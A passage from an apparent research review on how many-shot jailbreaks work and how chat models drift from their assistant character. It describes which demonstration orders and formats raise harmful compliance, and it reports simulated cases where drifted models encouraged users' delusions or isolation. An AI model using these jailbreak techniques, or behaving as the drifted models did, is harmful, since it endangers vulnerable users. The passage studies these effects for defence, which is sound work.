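The simplest form of character inference predicts the OLMo result, but explaining dilution requires a further assumption. Dai and Patel suggest that harmless exchanges strengthen the model's "helpful and harmless" persona, but answering an innocent question shows only that the assistant is helpful. Such exchanges are evidence against a reckless assistant only if the questions themselves provide that evidence. They could do so if reckless assistants appear in the model's training data mainly in transcripts full of harmful requests.

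Averaging could also cause dilution, without the model inferring any character. If an attention head averages over all the demonstrations, 32 harmful ones make up the whole average by themselves but only half of it once 32 harmless ones are added. Attention decay predicts the opposite of dilution, because any added text should weaken refusals.

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports a related pattern in models that process images as well as text, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5. Attacks succeeded more often as the harmful share of the demonstrations rose. The paper interprets harmless demonstrations as counter-evidence in a Bayesian update. But if the total number of demonstrations stays fixed, a larger harmful share also means more harmful demonstrations. The harmful-count hypothesis would then predict the same trend, so the pattern alone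 doesn't show that harmless demonstrations dilute the attack.

### What changes during training

The effect of harmless demonstrations also depends on a model's training. Dai and Patel could compare versions of OLMo from several stages of post-training because its developers publish them.

After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from sample replies, β₂ was +0.092. At that value, 31 harmless demonstrations raise the odds of compliance by about 37%. β₂ fell to −0.011, indistinguishable from zero, after direct preference optimization (DPO), the next stage, which trains a model to favor the better of two replies to the same request. It stayed near that level after the final stage, reinforcement learning.

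At the earliest of these stages, OLMo seems to have learned partly that the assistant answers whatever it is asked. After DPO, it separated ordinary helpfulness from compliance with harmful requests. DPO may have made the two characters easier to tell apart, or it may have replaced a broad rule with a narrower one. The comparison covers only one family of models and measures only behavior, so Dai and Patel leave open what changed inside the network.

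### Order and format

Dai and Patel tested the effect of order using 32 harmless and 32 harmful demonstrations. Compliance was highest when the harmful ones came last, lower when the two kinds alternated or came in random order, and lowest when the harmful ones came first or in the middle. Putting the harmful ones last rather than first raised compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Order made almost no difference in GPT-OSS.

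If copying favors recent examples, this recency effect supports pattern imitation over the simplest form of character inference, in which order has no effect. But a more realistic form of character inference might allow for a change of speaker or behavior partway through a conversation, which would make the latest replies the best evidence of who is speaking now. The lack of a clear difference between the first and middle positions is harder to explain if older examples fade steadily, because the middle position should then have a stronger effect than the first.

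Another experiment separated copying a reply's format from copying its behavior. Dai and Patel began every demonstrated reply with either the neutral word "Answer:" or a phrase expressing willingness to help, then checked whether the model's reply began the same way and whether the model complied.

When half of the 64 demonstrations were harmful, Llama used the neutral opening in 86.9% of its refusals and the willing one in 51.5%. It often promised to help and then refused. An agreeable opening therefore doesn't commit a model to complying, although the willing phrase raised overall compliance by 9 to 16 percentage points in Llama and OLMo.

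Gemma behaved differently. It used the willing opening in 52.1% of its compliant replies but only 0.1% of its refusals, as though refusing also stopped it from copying the format. The willing phrase lowered Gemma's compliance by 19 to 23 points. Dai and Patel suggest that it may have made Gemma more cautious or disrupted its usual way of answering.

Copying and compliance separated most clearly in Llama when only a quarter of the demonstrations were harmful. Llama still copied the neutral opening at least 86% of the time, but its compliance rate was 10.5 points lower than with no demonstrations. Copying the surface of the examples therefore can't be the whole cause of the jailbreak. Models may still be imitating a more abstract rule, since they may use different circuits to copy wording and to learn what kind of reply to give.

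### Why the studies disagree

The two studies' results conflict most clearly for Llama-3.1-8B, which both teams tested with 64 exchanges. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the compliance rate fell from 5% when all the exchanges were harmless to 2% when half were harmful and 0% when all were. In Dai and Patel's tests, it rose from about 23% when a quarter were harmful to 41% when half were and 51% when three quarters were.

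The hostile instruction is the most obvious difference. A model trained to resist many-shot attacks may respond especially cautiously when a prompt contains both an instruction to misbehave and a run of harmful exchanges. If the exchanges are harmless, one of these warning signs is missing.

The requests also differed. Kim and colleagues removed any request that their screening models answered under an ordinary instruction. Dai and Patel kept a much broader set, and Llama-3.1-8B complied with 33.8% of those requests without any demonstrations. Demonstrations may make a model more likely to comply with a borderline request without affecting its response to a flagrant one. In the smaller test set, each request accounts for two percentage points, so the difference between 0% and 5% comes from only two or three requests.

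Differences in the demonstrations may have contributed. Kim and colleagues took harmful and harmless exchanges from different public datasets, so the two kinds differed in style and quality as well as harmfulness. They presented the exchanges as text with speaker names, whereas Dai and Patel presented theirs as earlier turns of the conversation. Dai and Patel also placed the harmful demonstrations last in their main tests, where they have the most effect.

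The studies also measured different outcomes. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether each reply was harmful, while Dai and Patel counted every reply as compliance unless a classifier labeled it a refusal. An evasive or confused reply might count as compliance only under the second method.

Context length is unlikely to explain the conflict at 64 exchanges, because those contexts were about 16,000 tokens long in one study and at most about 32,000 in the other. It could matter for the most extreme results. Dai and Patel cut each demonstration to 2,000 characters, or about 500 tokens, so their longest contexts had at most about 64,000 tokens, too few to show any breakdown near 128,000.

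To settle the disagreement, researchers could test the same requests on the same models with a hostile instruction, an ordinary instruction and no instruction. In each case, they would fill the same length of context with harmful exchanges, harmless exchanges, meaningless exchanges or prose, and have one model write all the meaningful replies. If harmless exchanges raised compliance only after the hostile instruction, Kim and colleagues' result would depend on an interaction between the exchanges and the instruction. If prose raised compliance as much as harmful exchanges did in all three cases, the case for a general effect of length would be much stronger.

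Researchers need a separate control for dilution. They could keep 32 harmful demonstrations directly before the request and put either harmless exchanges or prose of the same length ahead of them. If both lowered compliance equally, the harmless exchanges would not be acting as evidence about the assistant. If only the exchanges lowered it, the model would have to be using their content, either as evidence about a character or as competing examples to copy.

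To test whether breadth matters, researchers could take all the demonstrations from one subject, make requests on every other subject, and repeat this for each subject. They could then compare the results with those from a mixture of subjects of the same size. Character inference predicts that the mixture will work better than even the best single subject. If it only matches the best one, Anil and colleagues probably got their result because they chose discrimination as the narrow source.

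## Whether inference and copying can be told apart

Many results so far, including the effect of off-topic demonstrations, fit character inference and pattern imitation equally well. This may be because the two explanations describe the same process, with copying being how the model computes the inference.

### One process at two levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for explaining systems such as the brain. The computational level is the system's goal, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps that achieve it, and the implementation level covers the physical parts or software that carry out the steps (*Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, 2020). *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) illustrates the levels with grammar. At the computational level, a language model completes sentences grammatically. At the algorithmic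 level, it might find the subject, work out whether it is singular or plural, and choose a matching verb. At the implementation level, particular neurons encode singular and plural.

Character inference could then be a computational account of a jailbreak, and copying circuits such as induction heads could help implement that inference. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) similarly argues that symbolic rules can correctly describe the problems people solve, even if something closer to a neural network solves them and only approximates the rules.

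Counting can produce a Bayesian answer. For example, an urn holds red and blue balls, and every proportion of red is equally likely beforehand. Someone draws ten balls, putting each one back, and gets seven reds. Bayes' rule averages over all the possible proportions, weighted by how probable each makes the draws, and gives the next ball a probability of (7 + 1)/(10 + 2) ≈ 0.67 of being red. A circuit that counts the reds, adds one, and divides by the number of draws plus two always gives the same answer as Bayes' rule, although nothing in it represents a proportion.

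Copying can also be Bayesian. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana et al., 2025) trained small transformers on a task in which each context contains labeled items and ends with a noisy version of one of them. When the items are unfamiliar, the best possible strategy is to copy labels from the context, weighting each by how closely its item resembles the last one, which is much the same as what a fuzzy induction head would do.

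The equivalence depends on the prior, however. Suppose instead that there are only two kinds of urn, equally common, one 80% red and the other 20% red. Seven reds and three blues favor the redder urn by (0.8/0.2)⁴ = 256 to 1, so the next ball is red with a probability of about 0.80. The counting circuit still gives 0.67. To reach 0.80, a system needs information about which urns exist, which the ten draws don't contain. In character inference, pretraining supplies the corresponding information about which characters exist.

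The strong form of character inference is a claim about the network's algorithm as well as its computation, because it requires the network to represent the character. Experiments can address whether it does, though perhaps not neatly. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation.

### What would still separate them

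A model that has inferred a character should show traits that the context never displayed. Suppose the demonstrations show an assistant answering gardening questions in British spelling. A model that has inferred a British speaker should give the temperature in Celsius when asked about the weather, even though no demonstration mentions a temperature. Copying from the context can't produce this. But the model might have learned from its training text that Celsius often accompanies British spelling, without representing a speaker at all.

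To tell character inference from copying in a jailbreak, researchers could check whether demonstrations of compliance also make the assistant ruder or less honest about itself. Another harmful answer would not distinguish the two, because an assistant that had only copied a rule to answer every request would also give one.

Inference should also depend on how plausible each character was beforehand. If two behaviors are equally easy to copy, but one is typical of a common character and the other of a rare one, the second should take more demonstrations to infer. With prior odds of 1 to 100 and 1 to 10,000, and each demonstration doubling them, the odds become even after about 7 and 13 demonstrations. A circuit that only counts examples would need the same number for both. A Bayesian learner that assigns higher prior probability to simple hypotheses would likewise need more evidence for complicated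 ones. The test works only if factors other than character make both behaviors equally likely at the start, which is hard to arrange.

The most direct test is to look for an internal variable that tracks the character and change it while leaving the context alone. If the model uses such a variable, every behavior that depends on the character should change with it.

### Known tasks and new ones

Wurgaft and colleagues studied when networks use prior knowledge and when they use the context alone. They trained small transformers from scratch on urns, regression problems and the labeling task, with between 4 and 4,096 different tasks in training. They compared each network with two ideal Bayesian predictors. The memorizing predictor allows only for the tasks that occurred in training, as when the two possible urns are already known. The generalizing predictor allows for the whole range from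 which those tasks were drawn, which for urns amounts to counting.

Networks trained on few tasks behaved like the memorizing predictor, and networks trained on many behaved like the generalizing one. At intermediate numbers, a network often generalized at first and then shifted toward memorizing as training continued. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity:

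log-odds of memorizing = γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

Here N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average error is on the training tasks. ΔK is a penalty for its extra complexity, which the researchers estimated by compressing a program for each predictor together with the data it needs. Early in training, the penalty outweighs the advantage in accuracy, so the network generalizes. As N grows, the advantage can overtake the penalty, but this takes longer when there are more tasks to store.

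With three fitted constants, the formula's probabilities correlated at 0.98 or above with measurements of which predictor each network resembled. But the complexity measure sometimes failed. In three versions of the labeling task, the researchers multiplied the generalizing predictor's program size by five to get a good fit.

Both predictors are Bayesian, so showing that a language model is Bayesian would not show that it infers characters. Character inference resembles the memorizing predictor, with a stock of characters known from training, while pattern imitation resembles the generalizing one. The same kind of network can learn either. Pretraining text contains an enormous variety of speakers but also a few types that recur constantly, so we can't infer from these small networks which strategy a chatbot uses. The preference for simplicity in this study operates during training, which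 doesn't show that a trained model favors simpler characters within a conversation.

### Two representations in one network

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for these strategies inside small transformers trained on dice rolls, regression problems and Markov chains (sequences where each symbol depends only on the one before).

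They began with networks that had learned three tasks, such as three differently weighted dice. They computed a task vector for each task by taking the average activations late in that task's sequences and subtracting the average over all tasks. Partway through a sequence, a network's activations were close to a weighted mixture of the three vectors, and the weights closely followed the Bayesian posterior.

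The researchers then replaced the weights with random ones, and the network's predictions moved toward those of a Bayesian with the substituted beliefs. For Markov chains, the average KL divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.23 to 0.06. When the researchers swapped two of the task vectors, it fell only to 0.14. These networks therefore have a variable for the current task, and changing it changes their behavior as we would expect if they were inferring the task.

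In a further experiment, three common tasks made up 90% of the training data and up to 1,024 rare tasks shared the rest. With many rare tasks, the networks also learned to handle tasks absent from training, using directions nearly at right angles to the task vectors. In the later layers of the dice network, these directions mainly carried the running frequency of each outcome, as a counting circuit would. The table shows how much of the benefit of context the networks lost on each type of task when the researchers suppressed one set of directions.

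| Data | Suppressed directions | Loss on common tasks | Loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | Task vectors | 211% | 12% |
| Dice | Context statistics | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | Task vectors | 132% | 13% |
| Markov chains | Context statistics | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | Task vectors | 84% | −1% |
| Regression | Context statistics | 3% | 85% |

A loss of 100% means the context no longer helped at all. Some losses exceed 100% because the researchers subtracted more than the full component, which did additional damage.

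In these networks, recognizing a known task and learning from context statistics are separate processes that researchers can disable independently. But the tasks were simple enough for a short summary of the context to suffice. When Yan and colleagues used sequences with nested brackets, where the next symbol can depend on the whole history, the activations no longer settled into a stable task vector. A long conversation may have the same kind of dependence.

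### Personas in a chat model

Yan and colleagues also applied their method to the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model up to 128 first-person statements typical of one of three personas (psychopathy, an interest in science, or agreeableness) and asked it for another. They expressed the model's activations as a mixture of three persona vectors and treated the weights as the model's belief. When the statements were psychopathic, the weight on psychopathy rose from 0.33 before any statements to 0.50 after 4, 0.73 after 64 and 0.95 after 128. Averaged over the three personas, the final weight on the correct one was 0.96. Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results.

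The figure of 0.96 shows that the model's activations distinguish the personas consistently, not that the model is 96% sure who is speaking. The researchers built the persona vectors from other contexts of 128 statements, so any summary that is consistent from one set of a persona's statements to the next would give a value near 1.

Another result fits averaging better than inference. When a context of 32 statements mixed psychopathy with an interest in science, the weight on psychopathy rose almost linearly with its share of the statements. An average would change gradually like this, but a posterior would jump from one persona to the other near an even split. For example, if each statement is twice as probable under its own persona as under the other, 24 psychopathic statements and 8 scientific ones should give odds of 2¹⁶, or about 65,000 to 1, for psychopathy. Inference could still explain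 the result, since a callous person can like science and the model may have inferred someone with both traits.

Yan and colleagues note that a single attention layer could compute the summary by pooling the statements. In the small networks, they tested whether changing the persona weights changes behavior, but they did not repeat this test on the model. In a yes-or-no version of the task, the weights correlated at 0.92 with the model's tendency to answer as the persona would, but this doesn't show which causes which.

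### Learning a hidden map

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) intervened in a pretrained model, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, although their task involves no characters. They placed 16 nouns on a hidden map, either a four-by-four grid or a ring. The model was given a random walk on the map, in which each word is a neighbor of the previous one, and had to predict a neighbor of the last word. It could do this by inferring the map or by copying whatever had followed that word earlier in the walk.

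Kowalyshyn and colleagues first tested for a preference for simplicity. Describing the grid takes 96 bits (24 connections at 4 bits each), and the ring takes 64. The model needed less context to learn the ring, as a Bayesian with a preference for simple maps would. They argue that copying would treat both maps alike. However, a random walk on a ring keeps returning to the words it has just visited, so a copying circuit would find earlier matches sooner. The experiment used only two maps, so it can't separate the effect of complexity from the effects of other differences between them.

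When walks from both maps were mixed, the activations for the 16 words contained both layouts in separate directions. The researchers expected copying to produce a single blend. But their numerical measure gives weaker support than their plots. It should fall as neighboring words move closer together in the activations, but it rose from 0.785 in short contexts to 0.828 in long ones, a change within its margin of error.

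The researchers then used activation patching, which replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another. They took the activations at the last word of a grid walk and inserted them into a run on a ring walk that ended with the same word. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model fully adopts the grid's predictions, patching scored 0.60 at layer 16 and 0.99 at layer 30. A score near 1 is to be expected at layer 30, because the model has only 32 layers and has almost finished its prediction by then.

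Patching in late layers also favored grid neighbors whose connection to the last word had never appeared in the ring walk, so the model couldn't have copied these connections from that context. But it could have copied them in the grid run, because a grid walk of 1,400 words uses each connection about 58 times on average. The result shows that the inserted activations carried information about the grid, but not that the model had worked out a connection it had never been shown.

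Steering provides better evidence for a separate variable. Adding a single ring-to-grid direction at the highest strength moved predictions in new ring contexts 45% of the way toward the grid, while random directions of the same size had almost no effect. Connections missing from the context were much harder to influence. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model uses some representation of the overall map and also copies individual steps.

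### Whether the shape of the curve can decide

If inference and copying predicted different learning curves, researchers could distinguish them without looking inside the model. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a curve for an ideal Bayesian learner. Unlike the belief model of Bigelow and colleagues, it has no discount that grows with the number of examples. With n examples, the probability of the next correct answer is

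[(P⁺)^(Kn+1) ρ⁺ + (P⁻)^(Kn+1) ρ⁻] / [(P⁺)^(Kn) ρ⁺ + (P⁻)^(Kn) ρ⁻]

Here ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the prior probabilities of the task being shown and of the alternatives, P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities of a correct answer under each, and K scales how much the model learns from each example. Suppose the prior odds of the task being shown are 1 to 1,000, with P⁺ = 0.8, P⁻ = 0.4 and K = 1. The probability of a correct answer starts at 0.40, reaches 0.60 after 10 examples and levels off at 0.80 by about 20. If K were 0.5, the same rise would take twice as many examples.

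Arora and colleagues compared this curve with Anil and colleagues' power law, a bounded variant of that law, and a logistic curve. They used small transformers trained on artificial data, then seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The table gives each curve's average error relative to the average probability, so lower is better.

| Curve | Small models, fitted to all data | Small models, predicted from the first 5% | Pretrained models, fitted to all data |
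|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |

The Bayesian curve was best at predicting later results from the first 5% of the data, but only when Arora and colleagues reduced the number of constants by assuming that some of the probabilities were equal. Without that assumption, its error on the same test was 0.182, the worst of any curve. In the pretrained models, most differences between the curves were not statistically significant. The logistic curve, which is not based on any theory of how models learn, fitted best on average.

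How well a curve fits therefore can't show whether a model is inferring or copying, and Arora and colleagues accept that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it. They argue that curves that level off at both ends fit real models better, and that this rules out the attention mechanism Anil and colleagues proposed for the power law. The differences in the table seem too small to support that conclusion, and even if it were correct, it would exclude only one possible copying mechanism.

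The same uncertainty affects their finding about safety training. They fitted the Bayesian curve to results from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, using personality questions and a many-shot dataset of harmful requests. Instruction tuning lowered the prior for unsafe behavior, but the posterior still approached its maximum with enough examples. If the Bayesian account is correct, training made unsafe behavior less likely at the start without removing what the model had learned about it. Otherwise, the fitted "prior" may only describe where the curve begins.

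### What is missing for refusals

The clearest separation of inference from copying comes from small networks trained on dice and number sequences. The evidence from pretrained models concerns maps and personality statements, which don't trigger trained refusals. Arora and colleagues used harmful requests but only fitted curves to the results. None of these studies shows whether a model that stops refusing has changed its estimate of who is speaking.

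An intervention during a many-shot attack could test whether the model is inferring a character or copying behavior. Researchers would first find a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes compliant assistants from cautious ones, and confirm that moving along it changes refusals together with other traits, such as tone and honesty. They would then add harmful demonstrations while holding the activations at their starting point along that direction. If compliance stopped rising, the attack would depend on the model's estimate of the character. If compliance rose as usual, the model could be copying the behavior without that estimate, unless it also represented the character elsewhere.

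## How far models move from the assistant character during conversations

To test whether a jailbreak changes a model's character, researchers need to measure how close the model is to its usual character. Lu and colleagues built one such measure, the Assistant Axis, and used it mainly to track models through conversations in which nobody was attempting a jailbreak.

### Building the Assistant Axis

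The Assistant Axis is a direction in a model's activations. To find it, the researchers compared a model's activations when it played many different characters with its activations when it answered as itself. They did this for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

1. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they drew up a list of 275 roles, such as editor, jester, oracle and ghost, and five system prompts for each role.
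2. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. The questions invited different answers from different characters. One asked how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work.
3. Another model judged how fully each answer was in character. The researchers discarded the answers that were not, then averaged the activations over the rest at a middle layer of the network. This average is the role's vector.
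4. They also averaged the activations from 1,200 answers that the model gave as itself, with a neutral system prompt or none. From this average they subtracted the mean of the vectors for fully played roles.

In short:

Assistant Axis = mean activations of the default assistant − mean activations of the roles

The researchers place a new reply on the axis by averaging the model's activations over the reply and measuring how far the average lies along this direction. A high value means the model is close to its default character.

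Any two sets of activations have a difference, so the subtraction alone doesn't show that the axis matters in the model. Lu and colleagues also looked for the direction along which the role vectors varied most, and it was similar to the Assistant Axis in all three models. Consultants, reviewers and evaluators lay toward one end, and ghosts, bards and hermits toward the other. The default assistant was almost at the extreme of the consultants' end, but had an intermediate position on the other main directions. The characters these models can play therefore seem to differ most in how similar they are to the assistant.

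Part of this structure exists before post-training. Gemma's main directions were nearly identical in its base and chat versions. When the researchers steered two base models toward the assistant end, the models more often completed sentences such as "My job is to" with descriptions of supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant. This fits the persona selection model, in which post-training selects and adjusts a character already available from pretraining.

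Steering also changed the chat models' behavior, so position on the axis affects behavior rather than only correlating with it. Models steered away from the assistant end more often gave themselves names and invented life stories. Models steered toward it gave fewer harmful answers to prompts that told them to play a harmful character.

This description is still incomplete. Together, the main directions among the roles accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat replies. Much of the rest probably reflects what the replies say and how they are worded. A single straight direction may also miss aspects of the assistant that the network represents in a more complicated way.

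### Drift in four kinds of conversation

Lu and colleagues simulated conversations about coding, writing, personal troubles (as in therapy) and the nature of AI. For each domain they invented five users with 20 topics each, which made 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. They repeated the experiment with three different language models playing the user, so that the habits of one model would not determine the result.

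In the coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed within the assistant's usual range. In the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved much further toward the other end of the axis. All three tested models showed this pattern with all three simulated users.

The tested models had no system prompt, so falling attention to one can't explain why they moved away from the character that post-training had given them. Li and colleagues measured a different kind of drift, in which chatbots stopped following an assigned instruction.

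The subject of the conversation mattered more than the number of turns. Coding conversations caused little drift, even though each turn pushed the start of the context further back. This is a problem for attention decay even if, as a defender could again suggest, the model depends on other cues near the start of the context. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) offers similar evidence, since its student characters visibly faded over unscripted conversations but hardly at all over scripted ones.

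The change could still be in tone or subject rather than character. When the researchers built the axis, every role answered the same questions, so differences in subject largely canceled out, but those differences remain when a reply about grief is compared with a reply about a software bug. It seems unlikely that the change appears simply because the axis places any therapist far from the assistant, since therapists were at the assistant's end in the base models.

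Case studies suggest that the drift affects behavior. In several simulated conversations, models far from the assistant end of the axis encouraged a user's delusions or supported a distressed user's withdrawal from other people. The models responded more carefully when researchers replayed these conversations with activation capping, which stops activations from falling below a set value on the axis. No user in these conversations was trying to break the model's safety training, but the models still behaved less safely over many turns.

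### Whether drift accumulates

Lu and colleagues also found that replies stayed close to the assistant character after requests for bounded tasks, technical explanations, edits and practical advice. Replies drifted away from it after users described emotional troubles, asked for writing in a particular personal voice, or pressed the model to describe its inner experience.

The researchers converted about 15,000 user messages per model into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. They used these numbers to predict the position of the model's next reply on the axis and the change in position since its previous reply. The predictions accounted for between 53% and 77% of the variation in position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in the change (R² of 0.10).

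Slow accumulation would produce the reverse pattern, in which the latest message predicts the change in the model's position well but the position itself badly. For example, if every emotional message moved the model one step away from the assistant, the same kind of message would always produce the same change, but the model would be two steps away after the second message and ten steps away after the tenth.

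Suppose the model's position depends only on the latest message, and an emotional message always puts it five steps from the assistant character. The latest message then predicts the position, but the change in position also depends on the previous message. The model moves five steps if the previous message was about code and zero if it was also emotional.

A low R² for the change is just what this second account implies when neighboring messages resemble each other. For example, let the latest message account for 65% of the variation in position, and let the rest be random noise. If the part due to the message has a correlation of 0.5 from one turn to the next, the expected R² for the change is

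(1 − 0.5)² × 0.65 / [2 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.65 + 2 × 0.35] ≈ 0.12

which is close to the measured 0.10.

Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, says the models drift steadily away from the assistant character in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. But this can happen without anything building up inside the model. If a user confides a little more in each message, and each reply depends only on the latest message, the replies will also move away a little at a time.

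The regression doesn't rule out an influence from the earlier conversation. The messages came from all four domains, so part of the high R² may only reflect the difference between talking about code and talking about feelings. The simulated users also wrote their messages in response to what the model had already said, so a message from the tenth turn of a troubled conversation is partly a product of the previous nine turns. In the regression, all of that earlier influence counts as an effect of the message.

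Character inference is consistent with the result if a few messages give the model enough evidence to settle which character fits the conversation. Further messages of the same kind would then change little, and the model's position would depend on the type of conversation, which any message from it reveals. The result is harder to reconcile with a version of character inference in which each exchange adds a little evidence and the model keeps moving for hundreds of turns.

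In one case study, researchers told Qwen to play a broker who deals in inside information. The model moved away from the assistant character when the user asked about the broker's invented past, and back toward it when the user asked for ordinary explanations. If the model were inferring its character from the whole conversation, the latest question should have had less effect, although this is only one conversation.

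### Distance from the assistant and harmful answers

A model can leave its default character without becoming dangerous. To see how often both happen together, Lu and colleagues paired each of the 275 roles with ten harmless questions, which gave 2,750 opening exchanges at different positions on the axis. They then followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions.

Models that were further from the assistant character in the first exchange gave harmful answers more often in the second. The correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52 depending on the model, so distance from the character accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. Models close to the character very rarely gave harmful answers, but models far from it did not always give them.

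The angel and demon roles lay about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis measures how far a model has moved from the assistant but doesn't identify the character it has moved toward, and character inference needs both to predict compliance. A monitoring system that relied on the axis alone would raise false alarms about roles like the angel.

The experiment also assigned each role through a system prompt, so it shows what happens after a model takes on a distant character, but not whether slow drift during a conversation affects refusals in the same way. The demonstrations in a many-shot jailbreak may show an assistant that is polite, organized and professional but does not refuse harmful requests. Such a character could be close to the default assistant on this axis and still comply.

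### Drift in long coding sessions

Fifteen turns is short compared with coding-agent sessions. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 real sessions, mostly on software projects, donated by 29 people. The longest contained 2,484 user turns.

At chosen points in a session, the researchers copied the context and added a question unrelated to the work, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" They recorded the answer and discarded the copy so that the question could not affect later measurements. Another model scored the answer from 0 to 3. A reply scored 3 if it kept the reserved manner of a default assistant, for example by disclaiming personal preferences, and 0 if it named a favorite without hedging.

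As a control, the same model answered the same question after meaningless filler with the same length and turn structure. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session. If a long context made a model less reserved regardless of content, both scores would fall and the gap would stay near zero. A positive gap therefore shows that the session's content lowered the score.

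Ding and colleagues tested 23 models from ten organizations on one session, in which the agent had taken 9,643 steps, such as reading a file or running a command. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the models. Among the models tested at all 12 chosen points, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nemotron Super 120B tied for the largest average gap, at 0.83.

A gap near zero between the filler and real-session scores can mean either that a model stayed reserved or that it showed little reserve to begin with. Llama 3.3 70B scored about 2.6 after both, so it kept its reserved manner. Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.9 after both, so it showed little reserve even after filler.

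The apparent conflict between these results and the slight drift that Lu and colleagues saw in coding conversations may come from a difference in method. They measured activations while the models were helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work with personal questions. A model could stay close to the assistant character during a task and still answer a personal question more familiarly afterward. The models also seemed to keep their basic identity, since questions such as "Who are you?" produced much smaller gaps.

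The next table shows when the gap appeared in four Claude models. Each number compares 25 answers after the real session with 25 after filler, so differences of a few tenths may be noise.

| Agent steps so far | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
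| 500 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Sonnet 4.5 changed its manner after a single step. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 took somewhat longer, but most of their shift had occurred by step 25, and they changed little over the next thousand or more steps.

The same pattern appeared when Ding and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions. The gap was present a tenth of the way through and then declined slightly. Most of these runs gave the model a fixed-size window, however, so later checkpoints did not have longer contexts. A smaller test that included the whole context provides better evidence about length. In that test, the gap changed by only 0.01 between the start and the end, though the uncertainty range was −0.17 to +0.18.

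The shift starts early and then levels off, which is consistent with models settling on a belief after a few strong pieces of evidence, or with their copying a style that is obvious from the first few replies. Dilution of the starting instructions would not produce this plateau, because dilution continues as long as the context grows. The experiment favors copying in one respect, because all 23 models read a session that Claude had produced, and most of them shifted toward the more personal manner of Claude's replies.

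When Ding and colleagues replaced the real session with a shuffled version or an unrelated session, the models' manner shifted by almost the same amount. Inference about a general type, such as an experienced colleague on a coding project, would predict this result, but inference about the particular working relationship between this user and this assistant would not.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Across the 57 sessions, the average gap was 0.165 points according to the main judge, but it ranged from −0.116 to 0.166 across five judges. When the work was repeated with other judges, the same models still ranked as most and least affected. In tests of newer models in September 2026, the gap was 1.20 in Claude Opus 5, 0.16 in Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 in GPT-6, so stability does not consistently rise or fall with capability.

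Ding and colleagues define drift as a change in manner and do not assume that an underlying character has changed. One of their experiments supports this caution. In Qwen 3 32B, they steered the activations back toward the assistant end of Lu's axis after a long session. The model's position on the axis recovered, but its answers did not become more reserved. The test steered only one layer, and Lu and colleagues needed to intervene at several layers at once for activation capping to work well. Even so, a model's position on the axis can change without a matching change in its visible behavior.

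### What remains after compaction

When the context is nearly full, coding tools compact it, usually by replacing older messages with a summary. This amounts to a natural experiment on length, because the context suddenly becomes much shorter while the task continues. If dilution caused the drift, compaction should undo much of it, since the system prompt would regain a larger share of attention.

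Ding and colleagues compared the drift gap before and after 169 compactions. The gap fell by 0.03 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.074 to a rise of 0.019. Before looking at the data, they decided to treat any change smaller than 0.08 as no change, so they concluded that compaction neither resets drift nor amplifies it.

This rules out a complete reset but not a partial one. The average gap in these sessions was only 0.165, so a fall of 0.074 would remove almost half of it. Also, if the fixed window is the same size before and after compaction, compaction changes what the window contains but not how much text the model has to attend to. The result is therefore weaker evidence against attention decay than one would expect from the number of compactions.

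Under character inference, drift can survive compaction because the summary preserves the evidence about the assistant's character. If the travel assistant has named six restaurants against its training, a summary could reduce those replies to one line saying that the assistant recommended six restaurants in Lyon. That line is nearly as informative about the assistant's character as the replies were.

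Literal copying should weaken more, because the summary removes the wording that the model would copy. Copying a general rule would not necessarily weaken, since the line about six restaurants also states what kind of answer this assistant gives. Researchers could separate these possibilities by keeping the facts about the task in every summary but describing the assistant's behavior in only half of them. If drift fell only when the description was missing, the summary would have been supplying the evidence of how the assistant behaves.

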